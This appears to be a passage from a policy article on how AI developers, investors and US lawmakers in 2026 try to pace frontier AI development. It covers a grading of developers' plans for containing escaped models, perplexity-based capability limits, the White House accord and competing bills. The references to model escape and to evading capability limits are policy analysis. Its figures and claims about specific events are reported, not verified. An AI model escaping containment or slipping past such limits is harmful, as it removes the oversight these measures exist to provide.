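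Outside assessments depend on what developers disclose. Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their published plans for containing escaped models. OpenAI got the highest mark, three out of five, mostly because it had paused work and described its steps. Anthropic and Meta got the lowest marks. A developer that had taken stronger precautions without disclosing them would have got no credit for them.

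Staff and investors can also influence how careful a developer is. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. Those researchers could find work at Anthropic or Google, so close competition gave OpenAI a reason to be careful as well as reasons to hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer of 2026. An accident just before a listing could be very expensive, which may have made caution more attractive than usual.

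### Asking everyone to slow down

A developer that is only weeks ahead can't delay for long by itself, but it can try to make its rivals delay too. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had repeated in its policy that it couldn't follow its own recommendations alone.

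Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the call. Altman wanted safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean an end to innovation (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside tests and a 60-to-90-day wait before a much stronger model helps build its successor. It would also put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training.

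On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed human ability, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress and helps prevent concentration of power. But they also argue for shared rules, so that careful developers don't fall behind. As Constantin points out, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

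They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token an average probability of p (geometric mean), its perplexity is 1/p. A model that always split its probability evenly among six tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 6. The loss that developers already track is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so cutting the loss from 1.9 to 1.8 reduces perplexity from 6.7 to 6.0.

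Inspectors could measure a model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts text, with little compute by using private text that no developer had trained on. However, reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model much more dangerous without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became far better at hacking. A fair comparison would also have to adjust for differences in how developers divide text into tokens.

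David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Sacks made a similar argument in July about attempts to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The charge has some merit when compliance has a fixed cost. If testing a model to a legal standard cost $50 million, Anthropic could pay for it with 0.3% of one quarter's revenue, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half its money.

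A compulsory wait that applied only to the strongest models would instead make Anthropic and OpenAI lose up to three months while smaller companies kept working. This would reduce their lead over the companies that Sacks wants to protect. Anthropic also says in its policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The danger of regulatory capture would be greater if the law exempted nobody, or if the leading companies decided which safety arguments were good enough.

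The US government began with voluntary measures. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but none of these measures requires a company to delay a model.

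Auditors could make existing promises more effective. Anthropic has promised to match its close rivals' precautions, but only if it has strong evidence that those rivals are careful. At present, it would have to rely mostly on what they publish for that evidence. If auditors could show that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all had strong safeguards, Anthropic would find it harder to argue that the promise didn't apply.

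*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being instructed to, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

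None of these is law, and any of them would need Trump's signature. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If it passed in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher before then, by March 2028.

The proposals differ in how well they would cover the companies following the leaders. The six-company accord includes Meta, xAI (through SpaceX) and Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, but not Amazon, whose Ergo is also open-weight. The MONITOR Act would cover any American developer whose models were strong enough. Approval before release is especially important for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. A rule that covers only the use of new models in research, such as Amodei's waiting period, would do little about a follower that publishes its weights as soon as training ends.

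Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are largely beyond the reach of all these measures. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host an unapproved Chinese model, but it couldn't stop people elsewhere from downloading one. Chip controls and defences against distillation can slow these developers but don't require them to test or withhold a model. Only the Chinese government could impose those requirements, alone or in an agreement with the United States. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.
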